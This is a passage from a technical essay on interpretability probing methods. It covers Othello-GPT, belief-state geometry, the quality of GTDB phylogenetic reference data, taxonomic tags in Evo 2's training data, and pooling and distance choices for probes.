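Ordinary distances can't reproduce this tree, in which the leaves A, B and C are each 1 from the centre X and 2 from each other. Since A and B are 2 apart and each is 1 from X, X must lie halfway along the straight line between them. X must also lie halfway between A and C, but then B and C would be the same point. If the leaves stay at distance 1 from the centre, the best compromise is to space them evenly around a circle, about 1.73 apart.

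Squared distances reproduce the tree's path lengths exactly. If X is at the origin and the leaves are at $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$, each leaf is at squared distance 1 from X, and any two leaves are at squared distance $1^2+1^2=2$ from each other.

The construction works for any tree. It gives each link a unit vector perpendicular to all the others, and places each word at the sum of the vectors on its path from the root. When we subtract one word's position from another's, the vectors for the links their paths share cancel, and each link on the path between the two words adds 1 to the squared distance. A tree of $n$ words needs $n-1$ dimensions.

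PAIR also showed that random vectors do almost as well when there are many more dimensions than words, because random directions are nearly perpendicular there. A network therefore needs no special mechanism to produce squared distances, because a tree that branches in random directions has them automatically. The evidence about grammar comes from the match with the *correct* tree, and that match is uneven. In BERT, the average distance between directly linked words ranged from about 1.2 to 2.5 depending on the grammatical relation, whereas the target gives every link the same length.

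### Othello-GPT: black and white, or mine and yours

The wording of a target can decide whether a probe finds it. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs, and trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its input was a list of moves such as "A4", with no information about the board or the rules. Its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memory of whole games can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% for another copy trained without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves.

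Li and colleagues then fitted probes to predict whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong at least 20.4% of the time, not much better than their 26.7% error on a network with random weights. A probe with one hidden layer reduced the error to 1.7%, while the same kind of probe on a random network had an error of at least 25.4%. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represented the board in an essentially nonlinear way.

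Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, used the same trained network but labelled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent, instead of black or white. In their tests, a linear probe reached 99.6% accuracy with these labels and 75.0% with black and white. A nonlinear probe for black and white reached 98.7%.

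The labels matter so much because a disc's colour depends on both whose disc it is and whose turn it is. Let $s$ be $+1$ for "mine" and $-1$ for "yours", and let $p$ be $+1$ when black is about to move and $-1$ when white is. The disc's colour is then the product $sp$, with $+1$ for black. If the activations hold $s$ and $p$ along separate directions, no weighted sum of them equals $sp$, because $sp$ is uncorrelated with both over the four combinations. A hidden layer can compute the product, but a linear colour probe could only identify the empty squares and would do no better than chance on the rest. About 53% of squares are empty in the data of Li and colleagues, so such a probe would score about 76%, close to the best linear colour scores in the two studies (75% and 80%).

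One of Nanda and colleagues' baselines looks unreliable. Their probe on a random network scored at most 37%, less than it would have scored by always predicting "empty". A better comparison is the 61.8% they obtained by always choosing the most likely label for each square at that point in the game.

Both groups also intervened on the network. Li and colleagues changed the activations step by step until the nonlinear probe reported a different board, with one disc flipped:

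$$x' \leftarrow x-\alpha\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(p_\theta(x),B')}{\partial x},$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the probe's reading $p_\theta(x)$ is from the new board $B'$. They edited the activations for the latest move, from the fourth layer to the last, and compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the new board, counting each missing or wrong move as an error. Over 1,000 positions that legal play could reach, the average was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 when they left the activations alone. Over 1,000 positions that legal play could never reach, it was 0.06, compared with 2.59.

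To flip a disc, Nanda and colleagues only had to add a multiple of the "mine" or "yours" direction at each layer. This gave 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without an edit. Erasing a disc with the "empty" direction gave 0.02 errors, compared with 2.73.

Both edits show that the network uses information about the board, but they work about equally well, so they don't settle which wording is better. Other evidence favours "mine" and "yours". Adding a vector once is enough to change a disc. The two players' moves alternate through the list, and some attention heads (the parts of a transformer that pass information between tokens) attend only to one player's moves. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) also reports that the linear probe succeeds on a one-layer version of Othello-GPT.

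The network can also find legal moves without the complete board. In the second half of the game, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. They suggest that simpler rules may be enough when few squares are empty. But editing the board late in the game still changed the predicted moves, so the network seems to use both the board and simpler rules.

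### Belief states: a target predicted by theory

People already had targets like grammar trees and game boards in mind, but Shai and colleagues derived theirs from a theory of prediction. Their data come from hidden Markov processes, which emit symbols while moving between states that an observer can't see. The probabilities of each symbol and move depend only on the current state. The target is the *belief state*, the list of probabilities that an ideal predictor assigns to the hidden states.

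With three states, every belief state is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about the state. For the earlier source that repeats 0, 1 and a random digit, a predictor's belief starts at the centre. It is at a corner after 01 and at the midpoint of a side after 10, but the next-digit prediction is the same at all three points.

The theory therefore assigns a point to every possible input before anyone has trained a network, so researchers can test whether a linear map from the activations recovers those points. One of the experiments described earlier used Mess3, a process with three states and three symbols. Its predicted points form a fractal because the same updating rule acts repeatedly on its own results. Shai and colleagues recovered this fractal and found that it emerged gradually during training, with the fit improving as the network's predictions improved.

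But on Mess3, a linear probe can't distinguish belief states from a simpler target, the probabilities of the next symbol. Those probabilities are always a linear function of the belief state, and for Mess3 the belief state is also a linear function of them. The probe would therefore recover the same fractal from a network that represented only next-symbol probabilities.

The process with 36 belief states is the better test because many of those states give the same next-symbol prediction. Shai and colleagues didn't find the geometry in any single layer, only in the activations of all the layers joined into one long vector. They explain that the last layer needs only enough information to predict the next symbol, so finer distinctions can disappear before it. This is reasonable, but joining the layers also gives the map more inputs. The theory also doesn't require belief states to be represented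 linearly, and someone has built by hand a transformer that solves this task perfectly without doing so.

Later studies moved towards real language models. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) uses the theory to interpret attention as moving information within the space of beliefs. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026), Balcells, Lee and colleagues gave six openly available language models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov processes. Thirty of the processes were new, so they were unlikely to have appeared in the training data. Once the models' predictions had settled, a linear probe recovered the belief states, with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99 depending on the model and process. When the researchers moved the activations at the last ten positions towards a different belief,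 the predictions shifted to match it. Inserting a random belief had no such effect. However, they had selected processes that the models predicted well, and they couldn't establish that the models use the part of the belief that goes beyond predicting the next letter.

*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) hid a variable in ordinary-looking prose. While a language model wrote the text, Jerpelea pushed its activations in one of eight unrelated directions, and the choice of direction moved step by step around a ring. A small transformer trained on the text encoded the correct beliefs about the current direction with an R² of 0.49. But a control transformer, trained on text where the variable could jump to any of the eight directions, reached 0.41 on the same documents. Most of the score therefore comes from recognizing the current direction from the text, and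 only about 0.08 comes from having learned the ring.

When Jerpelea averaged the activations for each direction, the eight averages formed a ring in the right order. The ring was partly an artefact, because activations just after a switch still carry traces of the previous direction, which is always a neighbour, and this moves the averages closer to their neighbours. Using only text from before the first switch removed the ring from the plot. However, a search for a ring in any plane still ranked the true order first of 2,520 possible orders, and a ring in that order explained 38% of the variation between the averages.

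Nobody knows the process that generates ordinary text, so there are no known correct beliefs to compare with. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched the language model Gemma-2-9B for triangles and their higher-dimensional equivalents and found 13 candidates. Components of the activations can form such a shape even if the positions inside it don't help predict anything. Only a few candidates passed tests designed to exclude this, and Levinson calls the evidence preliminary.

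### Stating the rivals

A target is too loose when other quantities would produce the same reading. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives an example from bracket sequences. To process nested brackets correctly, a network has to remember which brackets are open and in what order. Nesting depth doesn't capture this, because "([" and "[(" both have depth 2 but must close differently. Depth is the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing ones, so a probe can read it from any activations that contain those two counts. A successful probe for depth would therefore not be evidence that the network remembers the order. A better target is the ordered list of open brackets, tested at positions where the counts don't help predict it.

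In other cases a probe can identify the target by elimination. In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) tried to use a language model's activations to identify the path it had *not* chosen in a small symbolic world. When there are few candidates, knowing the chosen path can be enough to identify the unchosen one. Sion therefore built pairs of worlds with the same choice, the same candidates and identical activation vectors for those candidates, but a different unchosen path. A decoder that relied only on what the two worlds shared could be right at most half the time. The probe's accuracy was 0.521, not significantly different from chance (p = 0.18).

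When researchers can compute a rival quantity, they can also calculate how well it predicts the target. Balcells and colleagues predicted the belief states from the true next-letter probabilities and compared the resulting R² with the R² from the activations. For Mess3, the next-letter probabilities score 1, so no linear probe could provide evidence for belief states over them. The activations scored higher than the probabilities for a process they named Wing, but slightly lower for some versions of another process, Arch.

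Balcells and colleagues also gave the models sequences of independent letters and had the probe predict the beliefs that the original process would assign to the most recent letters. The R² was still surprisingly high for three of the four families of processes. In most cases it was higher for sequences from the original process, and that difference is better evidence for belief states than the R² values of 0.83 to 0.99 are.

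## Choosing a reference to measure against

Once researchers have defined a target, they need values for it. Othello's rules determine the correct board after every move. Evolutionary distances between bacteria can't be observed directly, so Goodfire took them from an evolutionary tree that other scientists had estimated. When a probe disagrees with an estimate, either one may be wrong, and even when they agree they may share a mistake.

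### Kinds of reference

| Reference | Example | Typical error | Cost to the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical measurement | Latitude of a city | Small random errors, and gaps where nobody measured | Scores slightly too low, and no evidence about the gaps |
| Curated database | The Genome Taxonomy Database (GTDB) | Wrong or outdated entries, uneven coverage | Results that can change with the next release |
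| Simulator or rule engine | Othello boards, belief states | None inside the simulated world | Exact scores that may not carry over to natural data |
| Expert ontology | Stages of blood-cell development | Sharp categories for gradual change | Apparent failures at boundaries that experts drew |
| Human labels | Parse trees in the Penn Treebank | Slips, disagreements and shared conventions | Slips lower the score, while shared habits can raise it |
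| Labels from another model | A language model's ratings of sentiment | Mistakes that the probed model may also make | A high score may only mean that two models agree |

Random errors in the reference labels make a good probe look worse. If annotators mislabel 10% of yes-or-no cases at random, a probe that is always right scores 90%, and one that is right 95% of the time scores about 86%. Systematic errors can make a probe look better than it is. If annotators mark every sarcastic review as positive, a probe can learn the same mistake and score 100%. This risk is greatest when the labels come from another language model, because it has usually learned from much of the same text as the model being probed.

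A simulator avoids both problems by generating the correct answer along with the data. *Learning Deep Phylogeny Through Epistasis-Aware Geometry* (2026), for example, tests its evolutionary model partly on artificial data built from randomly branching trees, so the researchers know the correct tree. Success on this data carries over to real proteins only as far as real evolution resembles the simulation.

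Some references combine several kinds. Weather researchers use "reanalysis" data, which merge measurements with simulator output. GTDB is a curated database, but the distances that Goodfire took from it are the output of a statistical model. For other targets, such as the inner states of a language model, there may be no outside reference.

### How GTDB builds its bacterial tree

GTDB collects genomes from a public archive at the US National Center for Biotechnology Information (NCBI). It groups genomes with very similar DNA into species clusters and chooses one representative for each. Release 232 contains 901,341 genomes of bacteria and archaea in 199,923 clusters, according to GTDB's *Release Notes*.

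GTDB's *Methods* page describes how the bacterial tree is made. Software finds the protein-coding genes in each representative genome and picks out up to 120 marker genes found in nearly all bacteria. It aligns the proteins so that each column holds the amino acids that different species have at the same site, then joins the alignments end to end. It discards columns that are mostly gaps and columns that vary too little or too much. To save computing time, it keeps only 42 random columns per marker, or about 5,000 in total. The program FastTree then searches for the tree and branch lengths that make these columns most probable, using a standard model of how often each amino acid replaces another.

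A branch length is the estimated number of substitutions per site along that branch. *Type-Strain-Anchored Phylogenomics Reveals Taxonomic Discordance and Functional Variation in Agrobacterium* checked its tree by collapsing branches shorter than 0.0002. Its GTDB marker alignment had 5,010 positions, so a branch of that length represents about one substitution in the whole alignment.

Goodfire describes phylogenetic distance as proportional to the number of mutational differences in the marker genes. That is roughly true for close relatives, but a site can change more than once, and later changes hide earlier ones. In the simplest model, where every amino acid is equally likely to replace any other, two species at distance $d$ differ at a share

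$$p = \tfrac{19}{20}\left(1-e^{-20d/19}\right)$$

of their sites. At a distance of 0.1, they differ at 9.5% of sites, almost one difference per substitution. At 2.0 they differ at 83%, and at 2.5 at 88%. The distances in *(Re)Finding A Phylogenetic Manifold In Evo2* were most common between 2 and 2.5. In that range, a small change in the observed differences means a large change in the estimated distance, so the result depends heavily on the substitution model. FastTree's model is more realistic than this one, but it faces the same flattening.

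Branch length isn't time either, because some lineages change faster than others. GTDB therefore uses a second scale, relative evolutionary divergence (RED), to decide which groups should count as families, orders and so on. RED is 0 at the root and 1 for every living species. For a branching point between them,

$$\text{RED} = p + \frac{d}{u}(1-p),$$

where $p$ is now the RED of the branching point just above it, $d$ is the length of the branch connecting the two, and $u$ is the average distance from the upper point to the living species below the lower one. In GTDB's example, $p=0.42$, $d=2$ and $u=3.5$, which gives 0.75.

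Goodfire measured distance with plain branch lengths, and almost all of the largest distances involved the Mycoplasmatales. A lineage can be that far from everything else because it changed quickly, even if it did not split off early. Probing for relative evolutionary divergence (RED) instead would change the target and might give quite different results for this group.

### How much such trees disagree

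Bacteria can pass genes to unrelated bacteria, so different genes in one genome can have different histories. Zhu, Mai and colleagues measured this effect in *Phylogenomics of 10,575 genomes reveals evolutionary proximity between domains Bacteria and Archaea* (2019). They built a separate tree for each of 381 marker genes and compared it, four species at a time, with a tree that summarised them all. Any four species can branch in three ways, so unrelated trees would agree on about a third of these quartets. The single-gene trees agreed with the summary tree on an average of 65% of quartets, with a range from 37%, barely better than chance, to 94%.

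Combining many genes produces a more stable tree, but the choice of genes still matters. Zhu and colleagues estimated the length of the branch between bacteria and archaea, relative to the depth of the two groups. With 30 ribosomal proteins, it was about ten times as long as with all 381 markers. Distances between individual bacteria and archaea, relative to distances within each group, differed by a factor of about three. Goodfire's tree contains only bacteria, so it lacks this branch, but the example shows how much the length of a deep branch can depend on the genes used.

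Zhu and colleagues' trees mostly agreed with GTDB's but differed in some deep branches. Parks, Chaumeil and colleagues (2025), in *GTDB release 10*, acknowledge that FastTree gives limited resolution of the relationships between bacterial phyla, the broadest groups. Even the same genes and program can produce different trees when the species differ. *Reclassification of the Taxonomic Framework of Orders Cellvibrionales, Oceanospirillales, Pseudomonadales, and Alteromonadales* used GTDB's 120 markers and FastTree on 783 genomes. In the resulting tree, the family Kangiellaceae formed a separate order-level branch, whereas GTDB had placed it inside the order Enterobacterales.

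*Context-Aware Phylogenetic Trees for Phylogeny-Based Taxonomy Visualization* notes that GTDB's tree files include a bootstrap value for each branch, which is the share of trees rebuilt from resampled alignment columns that contain that branch. This value measures uncertainty due to the choice of columns. It doesn't capture errors that affect every resampled tree, such as an unsuitable substitution model, and it doesn't give the error of a distance.

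### The ceiling that reference error sets

Suppose the reference gives $R = T + e$, where $T$ is the true distance and $e$ is an error. The readings from the network are $M = S + u$, where $S$ is the part that would stay the same if we repeated the measurement and $u$ is noise, for example from sampling only 5% of each genome. The *reliability* of each measure is the share of its variance that isn't error:

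$$\rho_R = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(T)}{\mathrm{Var}(R)}, \qquad \rho_M = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(S)}{\mathrm{Var}(M)} .$$

If the errors are unrelated to each other and to the true values, they don't affect the covariance, so $\mathrm{Cov}(R,M)=\mathrm{Cov}(T,S)$. But they do increase the variances that we divide by to get a correlation:

$$r_{RM} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(T,S)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(R)\,\mathrm{Var}(M)}} = r_{TS}\sqrt{\rho_R\,\rho_M} .$$

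The observed correlation is therefore the true one times the square root of the product of the two reliabilities.

For example, let the true distances have a variance of 81 and the reference errors a variance of 19. The reliability of the reference is then 81/100, or 0.81. A network whose readings matched the true distances perfectly would reach a correlation of only $\sqrt{0.81}=0.9$ with the reference. If the readings also had a reliability of 0.81, the maximum correlation would fall to 0.81.

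The ceiling also depends on which cases we test. Among close relatives, the true distances might have a variance of only 19. With the same errors, the reliability would be 0.5 and the ceiling 0.71. A probe can therefore appear to fail on close relatives simply because the reference doesn't distinguish them reliably.

Goodfire reports a correlation of about 0.9 on held-out clades. A perfect reading would give this correlation against a reference with a reliability of 0.81, but an imperfect reading could also give it against a perfect reference, so we can't tell the two cases apart from the correlation alone. The 0.98 correlation on other species seems to narrow the possibilities. If the errors were independent, the reading and the reference would each need a reliability of at least $0.98^2$, or about 0.96.

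The errors in a tree aren't independent. If GTDB makes one deep branch too long, every distance that crosses it is too long. A species held out at random usually sits beyond the same deep branches as its relatives in the fitting set, so a map fitted to GTDB can learn the error and score better on held-out species by reproducing it. Holding out whole clades reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because those clades can still lie beyond the same deep branches as clades in the fitting set.

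The network and the tree may also make the same mistake for a biological reason. Distant lineages that adapt to similar conditions, such as heat, can favour the same amino acids, and a tree-building program may then place them too close together. Parks and colleagues removed the most affected sites from the archaeal alignment in release 226, but their method couldn't handle the much larger bacterial tree. GTDB first describes a correction for the bacterial alignment in release 232, which came out after Goodfire's study. A genome's base composition also influences which amino acids it encodes, and Goodfire found that Evo 2's embeddings reflect base statistics. So two distant lineages with similar composition could be too close in both the older tree and the embeddings, which would raise the correlation. Repeating the comparison with the tree from release 232 would show how much this matters.

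### When the reference is in the training data

The ARENA participants who tried to reproduce Goodfire's result noticed that some of Evo 2's training sequences contain taxonomic tags. *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, the preprint of the Evo 2 paper by Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, describes how the tags were used. The developers trained the 7-billion-parameter model on 2.4 trillion tokens in two phases. In the second phase, "midtraining", which covered the last 300 billion tokens, they inserted a tag every 131,000 bases of GTDB sequence. The tag for *E. coli* gives its lineage from domain to species in about 125 characters.

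The developers left the tags out of the loss, the quantity that training minimises. Ignoring a lower weight for repetitive DNA, the loss was

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t\,\notin\,\text{tags}} \log P(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $x_{<t}$ is everything before it. Training therefore never rewarded Evo 2 for predicting a tag. But when the network predicts DNA that follows a tag, the tag is part of $x_{<t}$. Training did reward any use of it that improved those predictions, which was its purpose, since Brixi and colleagues added the tags to "help condition the model".

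Evo 2 therefore learned with taxonomic labels in its input, though it didn't have to *output* them. The preprint's abstract does describe Evo 2 as learning "from DNA sequence alone", but that sentence is about the effects of mutations. If a network reads "Gammaproteobacteria" before many different genomes, training directly encourages it to represent what those genomes have in common. It might then use the same representation when it recognises such a genome without a tag.

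The tags can't explain everything that Goodfire found, though. They name groups but give no branch lengths. The tags of two bacteria from different phyla share only the name of the domain, however far apart the phyla are, so the tags alone can't rank those distances. That information must come from the DNA, or from the DNA and tags together.

Repeating the analysis on a model trained without the tags would be a simple way to find out how much they contributed. Brixi and colleagues describe "base" versions of Evo 2 from before midtraining, and they released one with 1 billion parameters that never went through it. If the analysis worked equally well on a base model, the tags would not be needed to explain the result. Goodfire doesn't say whether it used the base or final 7-billion-parameter model, and both have 32 layers, so it may even have used the version without tags.

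Tags could also get into the test data. A random region of 4,000 bases from tagged sequence would include at least part of a tag about 3% of the time, so with five regions per species, about 15% of species would be affected. The ARENA group meant to avoid this, but its account is inconsistent. It says that the midtraining sequences have tags embedded in them and also that it chose that dataset because it has no tags.

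Evo 2 has to infer the species from DNA when no tag is present, but a newer model, *RAGenome* (2026), adds a taxonomy embedding to every input token. Probing RAGenome for relatedness could therefore just recover the taxonomy its developers put in. Humans and mice, for instance, share the parts of this embedding for superkingdom, kingdom, phylum and class.

Even without tags, the reference and the training data would overlap. GTDB calculates its tree from genes in the same genomes that Evo 2 was trained on, since Brixi and colleagues took their bacterial genomes from GTDB releases 214.1 and 220. Goodfire held out some clades when fitting its map, but their genomes were probably in Evo 2's training data. A stricter test would use species that first appeared in release 226 or later, after checking that their DNA wasn't among the environmental samples in that training data.

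### Checks before fitting a probe

Researchers should first check how well the reference covers the cases of interest. Nine species accounted for 40% of the 86,200 genomes that Zhu and colleagues collected, so the team selected genomes as different from one another as possible. The ARENA group's species made up 2.29% of the GTDB tree, which is enough for a study only if they are spread across it. Quality can also be uneven, because genomes reconstructed from environmental samples are often incomplete, and Parks and colleagues report that over 70% of bacterial groups at every rank are known only from such samples.

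Researchers should also record which version of the reference they used. Ebou, Koua and Zézé (2026), in *xgt*, warn that classifications can change substantially between GTDB releases. In the 2021 release, GTDB replaced 3.5% of its existing species representatives, according to Parks, Chuvochina and colleagues (2021), in *GTDB*. For example, the genome assembly for *Macrococcus equipercicus* had been wrong, and the cluster with that name represented another species, *M. carouselicus*. *Putative genome contamination has minimal impact on the GTDB taxonomy* reports that rebuilding the tree with only the clean halves of 4,525 suspect genomes had little effect on the classification. This doesn't guarantee that branch lengths are also stable.

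Matching the model's inputs to entries in the reference often goes wrong. The ARENA group took species from GTDB's metadata file and learned only after running them through Evo 2 that some were missing from the tree file. A two-second filter would have caught this. Biocore's *GTDB taxonomy* page, which accompanies Zhu and colleagues' data, lists GTDB classifications for 9,732 of their 10,575 genomes, but only 8,042 of those are in GTDB's trees. In *Large-scale benchmarking of prokaryotic annotation tools across thousands of species*, 4,660 genomes from one release dropped out, mostly because of obsolete entries, classification errors or technical problems. Such losses are unlikely to be random, so it's worth checking which groups they come from. Matching by name is unreliable because GTDB has renamed whole phyla, such as Proteobacteria, which became Pseudomonadota.

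Finally, a second reference makes it possible to estimate the ceiling. Let $A$ and $B$ be two references for the same target and $M$ the readings from the network. If all their errors are independent, the reliability of $A$ is

$$\rho_A = \frac{r_{AB}\,r_{AM}}{r_{BM}} .$$

Suppose references $A$ and $B$ correlate at 0.72, and the readings correlate at 0.81 with $A$ and 0.72 with $B$. Then $\rho_A$ is 0.81, and correcting for the errors in $A$ gives a correlation of $0.81/\sqrt{0.81}=0.9$ between the readings and the true values. For bacteria, if GTDB is $A$, Zhu and colleagues' tree could serve as $B$ on the genomes the two share. The two trees would share some errors, because they rely on many of the same genomes and similar models of evolution. Shared errors raise $r_{AB}$, which makes GTDB look more reliable than it is. A tree built from a separate set of genes with a different substitution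 model would be a better $B$.

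## From activations to a reading: layers, probes and distances

When the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 processes 4,000 bases of DNA, each of its 32 layers produces 4,096 numbers per position, about 524 million in total. The target may be a single yes-or-no label. To predict the target from these numbers, researchers choose a layer, the positions to use, a way to pool those positions, and a readout. A poor choice at any of these steps can hide a quantity that the network represents.

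### Layer and position

Early layers have combined little information from different tokens, and the last layers mainly prepare the next prediction. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of what depth adds. "May" is both a month and a verb, so its plain word vector doesn't fit the pattern of the other months. In the language model Gemma 2 2B, when the prompt makes the meaning clear, the vectors for the twelve months get closer to forming a circle from layer to layer.

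The useful layers in Evo 2 seem to come late. Goodfire's *Interpreting Evo 2* (February 2025) chose layer 26 because it had the most interesting biological features in an initial inspection of several layers. Goodfire suggests that the network needs few layers to turn what it has computed into a prediction because DNA has so few tokens, mostly A, C, G and T.

Scoring every layer is more systematic, and Brixi and colleagues did this for a classifier of mutations in the cancer gene BRCA1. But the highest of many scores is partly due to luck. If 32 layers were equally good and their scores had independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.01, the highest score would be about 0.02 too high on average. Neighbouring layers' scores have similar errors, which reduces the bias, but researchers should still choose the layer using one set of cases and report its score on another.

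In a model that reads from left to right, the activations at a position depend only on that token and the ones before it. Early positions therefore have little context, so Goodfire ignored the first 2,000 bases of each region when it studied the bacterial tree. Some quantities may need more context. Ciliates, a group of single-celled organisms, use only one of the three usual stop codons, and Brixi and colleagues found that Evo 2 needed windows of 4,000 to 8,000 bases to detect this. Goodfire's regions were 4,000 bases long, so longer regions might have given better species embeddings.

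With text, researchers often use the last token's activations, which can draw on the whole prompt but also reflect the token itself. Karkada and colleagues used prompts such as "In the year 1776", and Gemma splits numbers into digits, so the last token was a single digit. Years with the same final digits, such as 1735, 1835 and 1935, had similar vectors. For US states, the direction of greatest variation mainly separated two-token names, such as West Virginia and New York, from the others. A probe for dates or places could rely on either pattern.

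### Pooling: the resistance probes

Pooling combines the positions into one reading. Guntoro, Dack and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of pooling the activations at layer 26 to detect genes that make bacteria resistant to antibiotics. Their preprint, *Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes*, grew out of a hackathon.

Each positive example was a resistance gene from a bacterium in the chicken gut or on human skin, with up to 2,000 bases of neighbouring DNA on each side. Guntoro and colleagues paired it with a region around another gene of similar length and GC content, nearly always within 20% and 5 percentage points respectively. Both regions came from the same genome, so a probe could not score well just by recognising species that tend to carry resistance genes. The study used 2,229 pairs, and no genome contributed to both the fitting and the test data.

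Both probes give each position $i$ a score from its activations $h_i$, then take a weighted average over the $n$ positions:

$$z_i = w^\top h_i + b, \qquad s = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i z_i , \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i = 1 .$$

With mean pooling, every position has the same weight, $\alpha_i = 1/n$. The attention probe learns a second vector $q$, which sets the weights:

$$\alpha_i = \frac{\exp(q^\top h_i/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_j \exp(q^\top h_j/\sqrt{d})} ,$$

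where $d$ is 4,096. Positions whose activations align with $q$ count for more.

The mean-pooled probe reached an AUC of 0.888 and the attention probe 0.977, which means they ranked a random negative region above a random positive one 11% and 2% of the time, respectively. The test set had 672 regions, so sampling noise is unlikely to explain the difference.

Dilution probably explains much of it. About 12% of all positions, and roughly a quarter of those in positive regions, lay inside a resistance gene. Suppose a region has 1,000 bases of gene and 4,000 of neighbouring DNA, and the gene scores +3 if it confers resistance and −3 if it doesn't. If the neighbouring DNA scores −1 around a resistance gene and +1 around an ordinary one, mean pooling gives the resistance region −0.2 and the ordinary region +0.2, so it ranks them in the wrong order. If attention puts 90% of the weight on the gene,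 the scores are +2.6 and −2.6.

However, the mean-pooled probe learned from a label at every position, while the attention probe learned from one label per region. Guntoro and colleagues point out that their comparison doesn't separate the effect of attention from the effect of this difference in training. Training a mean-pooled probe on one label per region would separate them.

The linear probe scored 0.898 on simulated sequencing reads of about 300 bases, which came from inside genes and so contained no neighbouring DNA. If dilution were the only problem, we would expect a larger improvement over 0.888. But the reads' short length and sequencing errors may have cancelled out the gain.

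Linear probes also distinguished resistance to one class of drug from resistance to others, with AUCs from 0.989 to 0.998 for five classes. For genes that help bacteria cause disease, the AUC was 0.833. These scores don't measure how well the probes would detect a new kind of resistance gene. Bacteria exchange resistance genes, so close copies of the same gene can appear in both the training and test sets even when the two sets contain different genomes. Holding out whole gene families would be a better test.

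The attention probe is a simple readout, with 8,193 adjustable numbers compared with 4,097 for the linear one. Brixi and colleagues used a deep neural network for their BRCA1 classifier and reached an AUC of 0.95. That choice suits a diagnostic tool, where only accuracy matters. But a simpler readout is more informative about what the probed network represents, because a flexible one can do part of the computation itself.

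### Distances and shortest paths

Instead of scoring one item, a readout can compare two. The usual starting point is the cosine similarity of the two vectors, $a$ and $b$, or the angle $\theta$ between them:

$$\cos\theta = \frac{a^\top b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}, \qquad \theta = \arccos\!\left(\frac{a^\top b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}\right).$$

Cosine distance is $1-\cos\theta$ and angular distance is $\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between two vectors. Both compare the two vectors directly. If the items lie on a curved surface, the distance along the surface, called the geodesic distance, may match the target better. To estimate it, researchers compute the distance between every pair of items, link each item to its $K$ nearest neighbours, and take the length of the shortest path along these links between any two items.

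Four points on a circle of radius 1, at 0, 60, 120 and 180 degrees, show the difference. The path here uses only links between adjacent points.

| Pair | Straight line | Cosine distance | Path through neighbours | Arc (angle in radians) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° and 60° | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.05 |
| 0° and 120° | 1.73 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.09 |
| 0° and 180° | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3.14 |

The straight line understates the arc length between the two ends by more than a third, while the path comes within 5% of it. Cosine distances would not work as link lengths, because the distances for steps along an arc don't sum to the distance between its ends. For small angles, $1-\cos\theta$ is about $\theta^2/2$, so halving the angle quarters the distance. Three steps of 60 degrees total 1.5, less than the direct distance of 2, and eighteen steps of 10 degrees total only 0.27. Angles along the arc do sum to the whole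 angle, and Goodfire used them for the links in its species graph. On this circle the angle between the ends already equals the arc length, so a graph of angles helps only when the surface also bends in other directions, as real embeddings do.

A poor choice of $K$ can distort the estimate. With $K=2$, the point at 0 degrees links to the one at 120 as well as the one at 60. This shortcut across the inside of the circle shortens the path to 180 degrees from 3 to 2.73. With $K=3$, every point links to every other, and the path is the straight line, with length 2. With $K=1$, the two middle points may each link outwards, which splits the graph in half. *The Topology and Geometry of Neural Representations* (2023) defines the distance between items with no path between them as infinite. Using more points reduces the problem. With a point every 10 degrees, $K=2$ gives a path of 3.13.

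Goodfire chose the smallest $K$ that connected all the species, following Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley's *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2025). Under this rule, one isolated group can determine $K$ for the whole graph. In a tight cluster of 27 species, for example, each species has 26 close neighbours, so the members may link only to each other until $K$ exceeds 26. Raising $K$ to connect the cluster to the rest also adds links, and possible shortcuts, everywhere else.

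Modell and colleagues warn that false links can cause enormous errors and that researchers often have to prune the graph by hand. Pruning is risky if the person doing it can see the target distances, because they can easily remove the links that weaken the correlation. Reporting the correlation for a range of $K$ would show how much it depends on such decisions.

### Learning a flat subspace

A neighbour graph has no weights to fit, but the linear map behind Goodfire's ten coordinates does. If $W$ is that map, $e_i$ is the embedding of species $i$ and $d_{ij}$ is the distance between two species on the tree, we can write such a loss, with squared errors, as

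$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(i,j)\in P}\bigl(\beta\,\theta(We_i,We_j)-d_{ij}\bigr)^2 \;+\; \alpha\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert e_i - W^{+}We_i\rVert^2 ,$$

where $P$ is the set of species pairs and $n$ is the number of species.

The first term is the error in the distances predicted from the angles between the mapped vectors. The learned factor $\beta$ converts radians into branch length, since distances on a tree, unlike these angles, can exceed $\pi$.

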